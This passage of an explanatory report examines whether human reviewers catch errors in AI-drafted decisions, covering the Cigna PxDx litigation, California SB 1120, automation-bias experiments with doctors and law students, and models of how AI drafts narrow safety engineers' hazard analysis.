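Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that PxDx sped up payment for routine screenings. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit by patients, Cigna said that the 1.2-second figure was inaccurate and that its medical directors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It said they could work efficiently because the policies already reflected the medical evidence. In a separate filing, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx was an "algorithm".

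The point about efficiency has some merit, because a doctor may need very little time to confirm that the codes do not match when a policy rules out a test for a given diagnosis. But in that case, Cigna made most of the medical judgment when it wrote the policy. A patient who receives a letter signed by a doctor would naturally assume that the doctor had considered their case.

The patients sued in federal court in July 2023, saying their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna replied that its doctors did decide, using PxDx. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected that reading of the plans. The court reasoned that, even if it deferred to Cigna's interpretation, the promise could not mean that an algorithm may decide as long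 as a medical director "pushes the button". On a motion to dismiss, a court has to accept the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so the judge made no finding about what Cigna's doctors actually did.

In the same order, the court dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. Their complaint about how Cigna reviewed claims could still go ahead. An insurer can therefore be correct to deny a claim and still break a promise that a doctor would make the decision.

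The case was still unresolved in August 2026, with two of the six original plaintiffs left. In a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties proposed a schedule under which they would argue until March 2027 about whether the case can proceed as a class action. By that August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its witnesses had begun to testify under oath. The solvent plant's neighbour would probably not get comparable documents or testimony, because the neighbour would be suing a federal agency.

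California already allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny care as medically unnecessary. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, adds that AI and other software tools may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground. The professional must review the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances.

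The bill sets no minimum time, but nobody could review all of that in 1.2 seconds. Even the process Cigna described would be hard to reconcile with the bill, unless the "basic information" included the patient's history. A list of what the reviewer must consider is also easier to enforce than a word like "meaningful". An environmental law could likewise name the flood survey and the well tests as documents the signing official must read.

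### What each law requires

These laws, read with their guidance, generally require the reviewer to have authority and competence. None sets a minimum review time, and California's deadlines for insurers only limit how long a decision may take. A fixed minimum would be crude because some cases are simple. But an organisation can grant authority with one line in a job description, whereas it must pay for review time in every case. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that the power to override a system must work in practice, and that agencies should test whether a task allows realistic scrutiny under time pressure.

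The laws also do little to specify whose reasons the organisation must give. Most of them entitle the affected person to some explanation, but an AI system could write it, and none clearly requires reviewers to record their own reasons for agreeing with the machine.

| | GDPR Article 22 | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | UK Act and ICO draft guidance | California law with SB 1120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
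| Authority to overrule | Required by the 2018 guidelines | Required | Required by the guidance | The professional must make the decision |
| Competence | Required by the 2018 guidelines | Competence and training | Training in the system's logic and limits, under the guidance | A licence and competence in the clinical issues |
| Time | No minimum | No minimum, but "necessary support" | No minimum, but before the decision takes effect | No minimum, only deadlines |
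| Information | The relevant data, under the guidelines | The system's capacities and limits, and the risk of automation bias | The data and factors behind the decision, under the guidance | The provider's recommendation, clinical history and individual circumstances |
| Reasons | Information about the logic of an automated decision, under other articles | An explanation for affected people in some cases, under another article | Information about an automated decision, and a record of the human's involvement | Clinical reasons for a denial |
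| Applies from | 2018 | December 2027 or August 2028 | February 2026, with the guidance still in draft that spring | January 2025 for SB 1120 |

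## How often do people catch errors in AI drafts?

Laws that require human involvement assume that a competent person with authority will notice when a machine is wrong. In experiments, how often people notice varies widely with the task. In the study that most resembles signing an AI draft, most of the doctors missed each planted error. In other studies, people caught most of the AI's mistakes and did better with its help than without it. None of these experiments had an official or an engineer review a long AI-drafted assessment, so any estimate for the solvent plant has to rely on studies of doctors and law students.

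### Before language models

Much of the early research on automation bias concerned flying. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had volunteers do a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. The instruments were always right, so the volunteers could check the aid against them. People with the aid missed events that it failed to flag (errors of omission) and followed its instructions even when the instruments contradicted it (errors of commission). Volunteers without the aid were better at monitoring.

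In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed people's failure to catch automated systems' mistakes largely to attention. People checked these systems least when other tasks competed for their attention. Both experts and beginners missed mistakes, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevented this.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which clinicians gave up a correct judgment for wrong computer advice at rates of 6 to 11 percent, and a meta-analysis in which wrong advice made a wrong clinical decision 26 percent more likely. The systems in that research did tasks such as interpreting heart traces, so a doctor could compare one short output with one patient. An AI-drafted risk assessment contains hundreds of claims, written as if someone had thought about them.

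### Doctors who reviewed AI text

In 2025 Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

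At least 65 percent of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one caught all four. Five caught the ketoacidosis. Together, the doctors therefore caught an error at most 26 times out of a possible 80, or about a third. Afterwards, 90 percent said they trusted the AI's performance and 75 percent believed the drafts were safe to use.

Between 35 and 45 percent of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without edits. At least 65 percent missed each error, so at least a fifth must have edited each faulty draft without correcting the error. A reviewer can therefore edit a draft and still miss an important mistake.

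The exercise was a simulation, and clinicians seem more selective in practice. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4 percent of the AI drafts they were offered. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low adoption in real use and a near-universal need for edits. But a doctor may discard a draft without noticing any error, because a two-line reply is quicker to write. An official who receives a 300-page draft with two days left can hardly discard it and start over.

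Training might help people catch errors in AI drafts. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

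Doctors offered the unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3 percent for those offered the faulty advice. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. This is an average over all six cases, only three of which had faulty advice. If those three account for the whole gap, scores on them fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 percent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice was probably even larger.

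The trial shows that a person can learn about a model's failures, be free to ignore its advice and still make errors by following it. The EU's AI Act requires that reviewers be able to remain aware of automation bias, and these doctors would probably have met that standard. The trial had no untrained comparison group, so it does not show that the training was useless.

### Studies in which AI help paid off

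Other experiments have found that people gain more from AI advice than they lose. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Across 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing the AI's and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

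Rosbach and colleagues also found that AI help generally improved performance. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 images were tumour cells, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. However, wrong AI estimates led experts to abandon their own correct ones at a rate of about 7 percent.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports the lowest rate of harm. In this randomised trial, AI help reduced accuracy in only 0.6 percent of observations, partly because the AI was wrong in just 120 of 5,264. Twelve observations met a strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error, which is 0.2 percent of all observations but 10 percent of those in which the AI was wrong. A signer who wants to know whether review works should look at the 10 percent, because the share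 of all observations would be low even if the pathologists had accepted every AI error.

The pathologists also had the slide in front of them. A doctor editing a patient message or an official reading an assessment starts from finished text and has to look elsewhere to check it. That may explain part of the difference, although radiologists also have the image in front of them and have sometimes done very badly, as in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment.

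In that experiment, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 incorrect. The least experienced readers graded 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

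AI advice does not always improve average performance. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In a later trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer.

### Lawyers and court staff

The closest parallel to a signed assessment is a court filing, which a lawyer signs and can be punished for. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number has grown each year despite court sanctions. Fabricated citations are among the easiest errors to catch, because a lawyer can usually find out in a minute whether a case exists.

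The growth in bad filings does not prove that lawyers are checking less carefully, because the number could rise with AI use even if reviewers caught a larger share of the errors. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share that a detector flagged as containing AI text rose from about 1 percent in 2023 to about 18 percent in 2026. The count of bad filings also leaves out fabricated citations that someone deleted before filing, and it includes filings by people who represented themselves.

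New York's court system adopted a model rule in March 2026 that individual judges may apply. It requires anyone who files an AI-assisted document to "carefully review" it and independently confirm that it contains no invented cases or statutes. By signing, the filer certifies that the review took place. Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, objects that lawyers cannot know how much checking is enough without knowing how often a tool fails at a given task, how badly, and how easily a reader would notice. Existing studies measure how often particular tools fail, but not how serious the failures are or how easy they are to notice. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer filed documents with invented material even though the law firm's written policy required independent verification.

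Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) had more trouble with misleading summaries of real cases than with fake citations. One gave the example of asking whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might answer that the state's courts were split and cite a real case that doesn't support that claim. A reviewer who only confirms that the case exists would miss the error.

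*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging legal experiment, which tested AI as the reviewer's assistant. It covers debt cases in Los Angeles in which the debtor had not responded. Court attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, checking more than a dozen legal requirements in roughly 55 pages. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented it. People wrote and reviewed the paperwork in those cases without the researchers' tool, so rushed reviewers miss serious errors in ordinary paperwork too.

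The researchers then trained 66 law students to review such cases and gave them up to ten minutes for each. Half worked without AI, and the rest saw an AI recommendation on each requirement, with the quotations or tables behind it. The software searched for each quotation in the original file and discarded any it could not find. Students with the tool made the right decision on 6 percent more requirements and were 26 percent faster. The tool's recommendations were wrong 2 to 13 percent of the time, depending on the requirement, and the students caught most of those mistakes.

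With this design, the official at the solvent plant would see the exact passage from the toxicology paper beside the claim that relies on it, and might be able to do many of the checks in the 54 seconds available for each claim. The design would help less with judgments. The students needed more reasoning to check whether each owner of a debt had properly passed it on, and they found three of six defects with or without AI.

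### What changes the catch rate

Most of these experiments used AI output with far more errors than a good draft would have. The AI was wrong in 22 percent of Biro's messages, 30 percent of the later mammograms and half of the cases that Qazi's treatment group saw. Biro and colleagues suspected that their doctors relaxed because most of the drafts were fine. Patrick Hall, the chief AI officer at George Washington University's business school, similarly told American Banker in *Another potential AI problem* that people who find nothing wrong day after day will "tune out". If so, reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. The lung pathology trial is some evidence against this, since the AI there was wrong only 2.3 percent of the time and pathologists still seldom accepted its wrong answers.

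Whether people correct errors depends on effort as well as attention. In an experiment with 2,784 participants that Bengio and colleagues cite, people corrected fewer AI errors when a correction took extra work. An official who finds a false statement about groundwater may have to return the draft, ask for new modelling and miss a deadline, whereas accepting the statement adds no work that day.

In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, time pressure did not make pathologists abandon correct estimates for wrong AI ones more often, but when they did, their answers were further from the truth. Time pressure also led them to give the AI's estimate more weight. An official reviewing a risk assessment in a hurry might likewise accept no more false claims than before, but accept ones that are further from the truth.

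Experience gives some protection against AI errors. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, and when the AI was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to grade a mammogram correctly. Yet they still graded more than half of those mammograms incorrectly. Experience also has to match the subject, since a reactor specialist might not be able to tell whether a flood estimate is too low.

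*Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had directly tested whether fluent prose makes reviewers more trusting, though many people assume it does and the idea is plausible. Researchers could test this by putting the same errors in polished and clumsy versions of one draft and comparing how many errors reviewers catch in each.

There is better evidence on citations. In Chanda's study, when the physicians had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the cited sources supported the AI's answer. They kept it in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one source did. These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the support themselves, so some may have been persuaded by the AI's answer first and then read the source generously. The result is still worrying for drafting tools that cite their sources, as PermitAI does, because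 although citations help reviewers who read the sources critically, they can also persuade reviewers who merely find something relevant there.

Explanations don't always help people catch AI errors. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's output did not remove the harm. Worledge and colleagues cite studies in which free-form explanations made people rely more on wrong answers. They built their tool around other research suggesting that explanations help when they show evidence people can check. The decibel readings may therefore help a reviewer more than a paragraph on why the plant's noise would be minor.

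Accountability is the factor most similar to requiring a signature. In a follow-up experiment in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants made fewer automation errors if they had been told they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This supports the hope that someone who has to sign will check more carefully. But many organisations hold reviewers accountable mainly for speed. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at the information company Wolters Kluwer, told American Banker that reviewers with an incentive to hurry will probably defer to the AI. In her company's survey of 230 US bank professionals, the most common answer for the greatest human risk to AI safety at their banks was automation bias, chosen by 34 percent.

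A warning about a specific case also seems to help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and again put errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The rating can only help when the other models notice an error.

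### Does a human reviewer excuse a bad tool?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that rules requiring human review can make matters worse. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world, 20 of which restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Such policies typically let a government use a risky algorithm as long as a person oversees its individual decisions.

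Green reads the vast majority of research as suggesting that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. If that is right, human review provides little protection but still serves as the reason for allowing the tool. An agency can then adopt a faulty algorithm with a false sense of security. When the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the junior employee who approved the output, although neither gave that employee a realistic chance of catching the error.

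Green would keep the human reviewer but require an agency to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision at all, and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the tool. Some algorithms would fail at that stage regardless of how much human oversight was planned.

Green wrote before language models drafted assessments, and mostly about algorithms that score individuals, for example to advise a judge on releasing a defendant. The argument also applies fairly well to drafting tools like PermitAI. An agency can feel comfortable with such a tool largely because experts are supposed to review its drafts. Green's argument implies that the agency should have to measure how many of the tool's mistakes its experts catch before using it.

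One reply is that Green's reading of the evidence is too bleak. The law students in Los Angeles caught most of the AI's errors and made better decisions than students without it. Without the tool, the court had granted all 92 randomly sampled requests for judgment, including six with defects that should have ruled it out. An imperfect reviewer with a tool may be safer than an overworked reviewer without one. Green could accept this, since the proposal calls for evidence from trials like the one with the students. The reply therefore supports particular tools that researchers have tested with real reviewers, but gives much less support to a general rule that a human signature makes any tool acceptable.

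*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) accepts that caseworkers may approve AI output without thinking, but argues that agencies can push them to use their judgment, for instance by using random audits to find people who approve too much too quickly. Green's objection would still apply until someone showed that these audits lead reviewers to catch a larger share of errors.

Some doctors argue in a JAMA essay, summarised by Medical Economics, that human supervision could make care worse, because when AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms the two together. The Los Angeles study fits this claim poorly. The AI tool beat unaided students on all seven legal requirements, but students using the tool did slightly better than the tool alone on six of them. That advantage was not statistically significant.

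The essay's argument is also harder to apply to a permit. Researchers can compare the doctor with the machine because a diagnosis usually turns out to be right or wrong. They have no comparable way to score an official's view that a riverside site is acceptable for a solvent plant.

### Eight errors in 400 claims

If 2 percent of the 400 factual claims in the solvent-plant draft are wrong, the draft contains eight errors. A reader who catches 60 percent of them would miss 3.2 on average. The 60 percent rate is assumed. It is nearly twice the rate at which the doctors caught errors in AI-drafted messages, and perhaps close to what people achieve with good tools and some time.

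A second reader helps only by catching errors that the first missed. If the second reader also catches 60 percent of errors, independently of the first, 40 percent of the 3.2 missed errors remain, or about 1.3. If both readers miss the same errors, all 3.2 remain.

Two people who review a draft without conferring can still miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose four of the eight errors are as obvious as boric acid in a gas-cooled reactor, and a reader has a 90 percent chance of catching each. The other four are as hard to spot as the wrong leak rate, and a reader has a 30 percent chance of catching each. The average catch rate is still 60 percent, so one reader still leaves 3.2 errors on average. But a second reader reduces that only to 2.0, nearly all of them subtle.

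| Who reads the draft | Errors left, on average | Chance that none are left |
|---|---|---|
| One reader who catches a third | 5.3 | Less than 0.1% |
| One reader who catches 60% | 3.2 | 1.7% |
| Two such readers with the same blind spots | 3.2 | 1.7% |
| Two such readers, with half the errors obvious and half subtle | 2.0 | 6% |
| Two such readers, fully independent | 1.3 | 25% |

The figures in the last column rest on the assumption that catching one error does not make a reader more or less likely to catch another. On that assumption, even after two fully independent readers had checked them, three out of four drafts would still contain at least one error. Someone who signed to certify that a draft was completely accurate would usually be wrong, even if they signed honestly.

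The official with two days may catch far fewer than 60 percent of the errors. After reading the draft, they have time to check 36 claims properly. If they pick the claims at random and reading alone reveals no errors, they will find an average of 0.7 of the eight errors. They might reasonably feel reassured if all 36 claims were correct, but a draft with eight errors would produce that result 47 percent of the time. To catch 60 percent by random checks alone, the official would need to check 240 claims, which would take five full working days.

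A better model can make the final assessment more accurate even if the reader catches a smaller share of the errors. Suppose only 0.5 percent of the claims are wrong, so the draft has two errors, and the reader has grown so used to good drafts that the catch rate falls to 20 percent. On average 1.6 errors remain, half as many as the careful reader left in the worse draft. But the reader has removed only 0.4 errors instead of 4.8, so the review now adds very little to the draft's accuracy.

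These averages count all errors equally, but the official can focus on claims that could change the decision. A wrong distance to the nearest drinking-water well could change it, while a wrong date for a public meeting probably could not. If 30 of the 400 claims could change the decision, the official can check all 30 in five hours, with an hour to spare. Many errors in the other claims would remain, but the permit would not depend on them. The official still has to identify the right 30, and can choose only from claims in the draft.

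## What can a finished draft keep a reviewer from seeing?

Checking a draft's claims against sources will not reveal what the draft leaves out. Suppose the official checks the 30 claims that could change the decision, and all of them are true. According to the draft, the solvent tanks stand above the highest recorded flood and the nearest fire station is ten minutes away. The draft does not mention that the same flood would cover the only road to the plant.

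A draft also settles which alternatives the official compares. If it covers only the riverside plant, a larger plant on the same site and no plant at all, the official may never think of the empty industrial estate five miles away. The court in *Greene County* feared the same loss of alternatives. The draft's conclusion also makes it easier to agree than to disagree, because an official who doubts that the effects are minor has to write an argument instead of just signing.

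Human drafters also leave things out and favour their own conclusions, but staff who spend weeks on an assessment may well visit the site. An official reviewing an AI draft may start thinking about the site only after reading the draft's list of what matters there.

### People rarely notice what a list leaves out

Psychologists studied this problem long before language models, using fault trees, diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, removed branches and asked people to judge how likely the remaining causes were. People were "quite insensitive" to what was missing. They also judged a cause more important when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one. By analogy, a draft with three headings on noise and one on flooding might make noise seem the greater danger.

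When specific causes are removed from a fault tree, people should raise their estimate for the branch that covers "all other" causes. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) confirmed that they don't raise it enough, and found that this is largely because the missing causes don't come to mind. A warning at the end of a draft that other risks may exist would therefore probably not help much.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) tested a similar effect with AI by having 29 developers look for problems in code, sometimes unaided and sometimes starting from a review ChatGPT had written. Developers who had the AI review concentrated on the places it pointed to and overlooked problems elsewhere, according to a summary in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026). They saved no time, even when the review they started from was excellent.

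### The competence shadow

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) models this effect mathematically for safety engineering. The "competence shadow" is the systematic way an AI-generated analysis narrows an engineer's reasoning. Gaps in the AI's competence limit which problems the engineer thinks of, which scenarios they evaluate and which safeguards are kept.

Siddique divides competence into domain knowledge, knowledge of safety standards, experience of how systems fail in use, understanding of context, and judgment. Siddique argues that AI systems do well on standards and paperwork but lack the experience, context and judgment that people gain by seeing how their predictions turn out. When assessing a robot that cares for old people at home, an AI might list mechanical failures and collisions but miss that a user with dementia may not understand a warning signal.

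The model has four mechanisms, each with a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means no harm. The first is framing (α). An official who reads separate chapters on floods and fires is less likely to think of a flood that delays the fire brigade. Siddique assumes reviewers can still think of 80 percent of possible failures, so α is 0.8.

Attention (β) is the share of effort left for looking beyond the draft. Checking listed items is a finite task with visible progress, while a search for missing ones may turn up nothing. Siddique sets β at 0.3. Confidence (η) is the chance that engineers keep a finding the AI did not make. They may doubt themselves when they disagree with a system trained on so many analyses. Siddique sets η at 0.7. Time (γ) is the share of the usual schedule that remains after managers see a draft appear in minutes. A cut from 40 hours to 24 makes γ 0.6.

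Siddique multiplies these numbers and gets about 0.10, the share of their normal ability that reviewers keep for finding what the AI missed. An engineer who would find 85 percent of safety-critical issues working alone would find less than 9 percent of the ones missing from the draft.

### Four ways to divide the work

The harm depends on who does what, and in what order. In the table, Q is the expected share of safety-critical issues that appear in the final analysis, h is the chance that an engineer working alone finds a given issue, and a is the AI's chance. Siddique sets h at 0.85 and a at 0.65. The number of engineers is k, and w is the product αβηγ.

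| Way of working | Formula | Result in Siddique's example |
|---|---|---|
| The AI drafts and engineers review | Q = a + (1 − a)[1 − (1 − wh)ᵏ] | 68%, with one engineer |
| Engineers and the AI work separately, and a lead analyst combines the results | Q = 1 − ρs − (1 − ρ)(1 − h)ᵏ(1 − a) | 88%, with three engineers |
| Engineers do the analysis, and the AI only formats and cross-references | Q = h(1 − εδ) | 84% |
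| An engineer does the analysis first, and the AI then looks for gaps | Q = h + (1 − h)c(1 − r)a | 90% |

The top formula counts everything the AI found, plus anything the reviewers find that it missed. It assumes that reviewers never reject a correct AI finding.

When engineers and the AI work separately, nobody sees the AI's list too early, but they may all miss the same issues. The strength of that overlap is ρ (0.3), and the chance that an issue lies in a shared blind spot is s (0.4). When the AI only formats, the danger is that its clerical work includes some safety reasoning, which has a chance of ε (0.03) and affects a share δ (0.5) of issues. When the engineer goes first, r (0.3) is how far the engineer's list restricts the AI's search, and c (0.7) is the chance that the engineer accepts a good suggestion.

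The solvent-plant official works in the first of these ways, which Siddique calls the unexamined default in safety engineering research. With one reviewer, this approach does no harm only if a is at least h(1 − w)/(1 − wh). Siddique reports this threshold as 0.74, but the formula gives 0.84 with the stated values. At that higher threshold, the AI would have to be nearly as good as the engineer before the engineer could safely start from its draft.

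The formulas follow from the assumptions, but Siddique did not test any of them on engineers. Even the claim that the mechanisms multiply is an assumption built into the definition of w. Siddique describes the values as illustrative and calls for controlled studies to measure them. The supporting evidence comes from other kinds of work, such as a field experiment in which 758 consultants did 19 percentage points worse with AI on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

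The example also compares one reviewer with three engineers. With one engineer in each case, separate work finds 84 percent, far more than reviewing a draft but slightly less than the 85 percent the engineer finds without AI. With three engineers in each case, separate work finds 88 percent and reviewing a draft finds 73 percent. In a fair comparison, separate work still beats reviewing a draft, as Siddique ranks them, but the apparent gain over working without AI disappears.

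### How many hazards do AI models find?

The model's result depends heavily on *a*, the share of issues the AI finds. Research on AI hazard analysis provides no single value for *a*, partly because few studies start with a complete list of real hazards.

Collier, Gruss and Abrahams (2025), in *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, asked ChatGPT 3.5 in November 2023 to assess six household products with a history of recalls. Thirteen product safety experts returned 24 reviews. They rated the completeness of its lists of possible failures good or better in 79 percent of reviews, but its estimates of likelihood poor or fair in about 70 percent. The ratings are opinions about quality, so they don't show what share of the hazards ChatGPT found.

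ChatGPT's list for fire extinguishers left out the pressure vessel, a serious omission because the part is so critical that it needs regular outside inspection. ChatGPT also proposed keeping fire extinguishers wherever people use dry-erase markers, and building eye protection into a hammer. One expert remarked that the hammer advice would make as much sense for a steak, a car or an airplane. A reviewer can quickly cross out the silly proposals, but nothing in the draft shows that the pressure vessel is missing.

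Other researchers tested AI on formal methods of hazard analysis. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), Diemert and Weber had an analyst explore the causes of hazards in a chat with ChatGPT. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) tested four models on hazard and operability studies, in which chemical engineers ask questions such as what would happen if a pipe carried too much or too little fluid. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* covered 19 models and 404 laboratory scenarios.

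Siddique also cites two studies by the safety researcher Ioannis Dokas and colleagues. The first, from 2024, used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for commands that would be dangerous if given wrongly, too late or not at all. *From hallucinations to hazards* (2026) benchmarked several models. Their results varied significantly between categories of hazard, so a good average score could hide a category in which a model misses many hazards.

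| Study | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diemert and Weber | ChatGPT | 64% of responses contained something useful, according to Siddique |
| Dokas and colleagues, 2024 | ChatGPT-4 | Experts had to correct about half of the dangerous commands it listed, according to Siddique |
| *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* | 19 models | None scored above 70% at identifying hazards |
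| *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* | Four models | 19 to 37% of the scenarios were valid |

Newer models have some of the same weaknesses. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases from carmakers' and suppliers' safety projects and tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In every case, a car delivers drive force when it shouldn't. The models had to describe what could happen in each situation, identify who was at risk and assign a risk class.

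Given a few examples, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. No model scored above 0.2 for matching the experts' account of how the failure would lead to harm in that situation, and the models often left out important details of the scenario. The best score for choosing the risk class was 0.26, on a measure that counts rare and common classes equally.

The models' mistakes about risk class could also give a reviewer a false starting point. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the models put 15 percent of the cases that needed special safety measures into the class that needs none. When the models were asked to write out their reasoning before answering, that share rose to 41 percent. A reviewer who saw the reasoning might find the wrong class more convincing. The test does not measure missed hazards, because the researchers told the models what had failed.

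*Physical-Hazard Evaluation of Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Tsyganskiy, 2026) tested, on a small scale, whether models warn of dangers they aren't asked about. Eight 2026 models answered 12 everyday questions, each with a hidden danger. In one, a person planned to tip a tall, full freezer onto a corner and "walk" it across the kitchen, and asked only how long to wait before switching it back on. The models' scores for warning of the danger unprompted ranged from 0.41 to 1.00. After one neutral question about whether anything could be unsafe, all eight scored at least 0.94. They rarely raised false alarms about situations that only seemed dangerous.

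This was a pilot study in a student journal, and no outside expert checked the questions. But it suggests that a model may omit a hazard because nobody asked about it, even when it could easily explain the hazard. If the solvent-plant official asks the AI what a flood would do to the fire brigade, it might well mention the road, but the official would have to think of asking.

Hazards that arise from a combination of ordinary conditions may be especially easy to miss. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026) gave five models, including the older ChatGPT-4o, readings from several sensors. The models almost always flagged a single reading that passed its limit, but they rarely or never gave a warning when several readings were high and each stayed below its limit. No outside experts had confirmed that those combinations were dangerous, so the models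 may sometimes have been right not to warn. An environmental assessment can fail in the same way if it treats noise, fumes and traffic in separate chapters and finds each one acceptable.

### Can a draft widen the search?

Supporters of AI drafting can answer that tired engineers forget hazards too, and that an imperfect list is better than none. ChatGPT often surprised Collier's experts with how many failures it listed, including some that were not obvious. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, applied STPA to an emergency braking system and an electricity network. They found ChatGPT inadequate by itself but concluded that, with careful design, it might outperform human experts.

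Software can also work through combinations that people find tedious. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built an STPA tool that creates a blank entry for each of four ways every command could be unsafe. The AI must fill each entry by describing a danger or explaining why there is none. But an AI first lists who or what gives the commands, and it has no blank entries to work through for that step. If the list omits the fire brigade, the tool won't create an entry for the brigade arriving late.

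Better models may leave fewer gaps of this kind. When Tetteh and colleagues ran the tool on its own design, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered all eight principles for governing such tools, while a less capable pair recovered three. But the tool's instructions already encoded those principles, so recovering them is weaker evidence than finding a hazard that nobody had written down.

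Siddique's model also gives this view more support than *The Competence Shadow* acknowledges. The paper compares a reviewer of an AI draft who has 40 percent less time than usual with an engineer who has the usual amount. With the same time cut, an engineer working alone finds 51 percent of the issues, while the reviewer finds 68 percent. Siddique states that time pressure affects the engineer's initial analysis, but the formula for the engineer-first method leaves it out. Applying the same cut there lowers the share of issues found from 90 percent to 67, and the method loses most of its advantage. An AI draft could therefore help an official who has only two days, even if it would harm a well-staffed team.

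A longer list also takes longer to review. At the validity rates in the hazard and operability study, a reviewer who receives 100 scenarios has to discard at least 63. Fraunhofer IKS's *From "ChatGPT, list hazards" to reliable hazard identification* describes a structured workflow that did better than simple prompting and saved experts' time, but the workflow's results were less complete than those of experts working without AI. For a minor project, an organisation might reasonably accept less complete results to save time, as long as it knows it is doing so.

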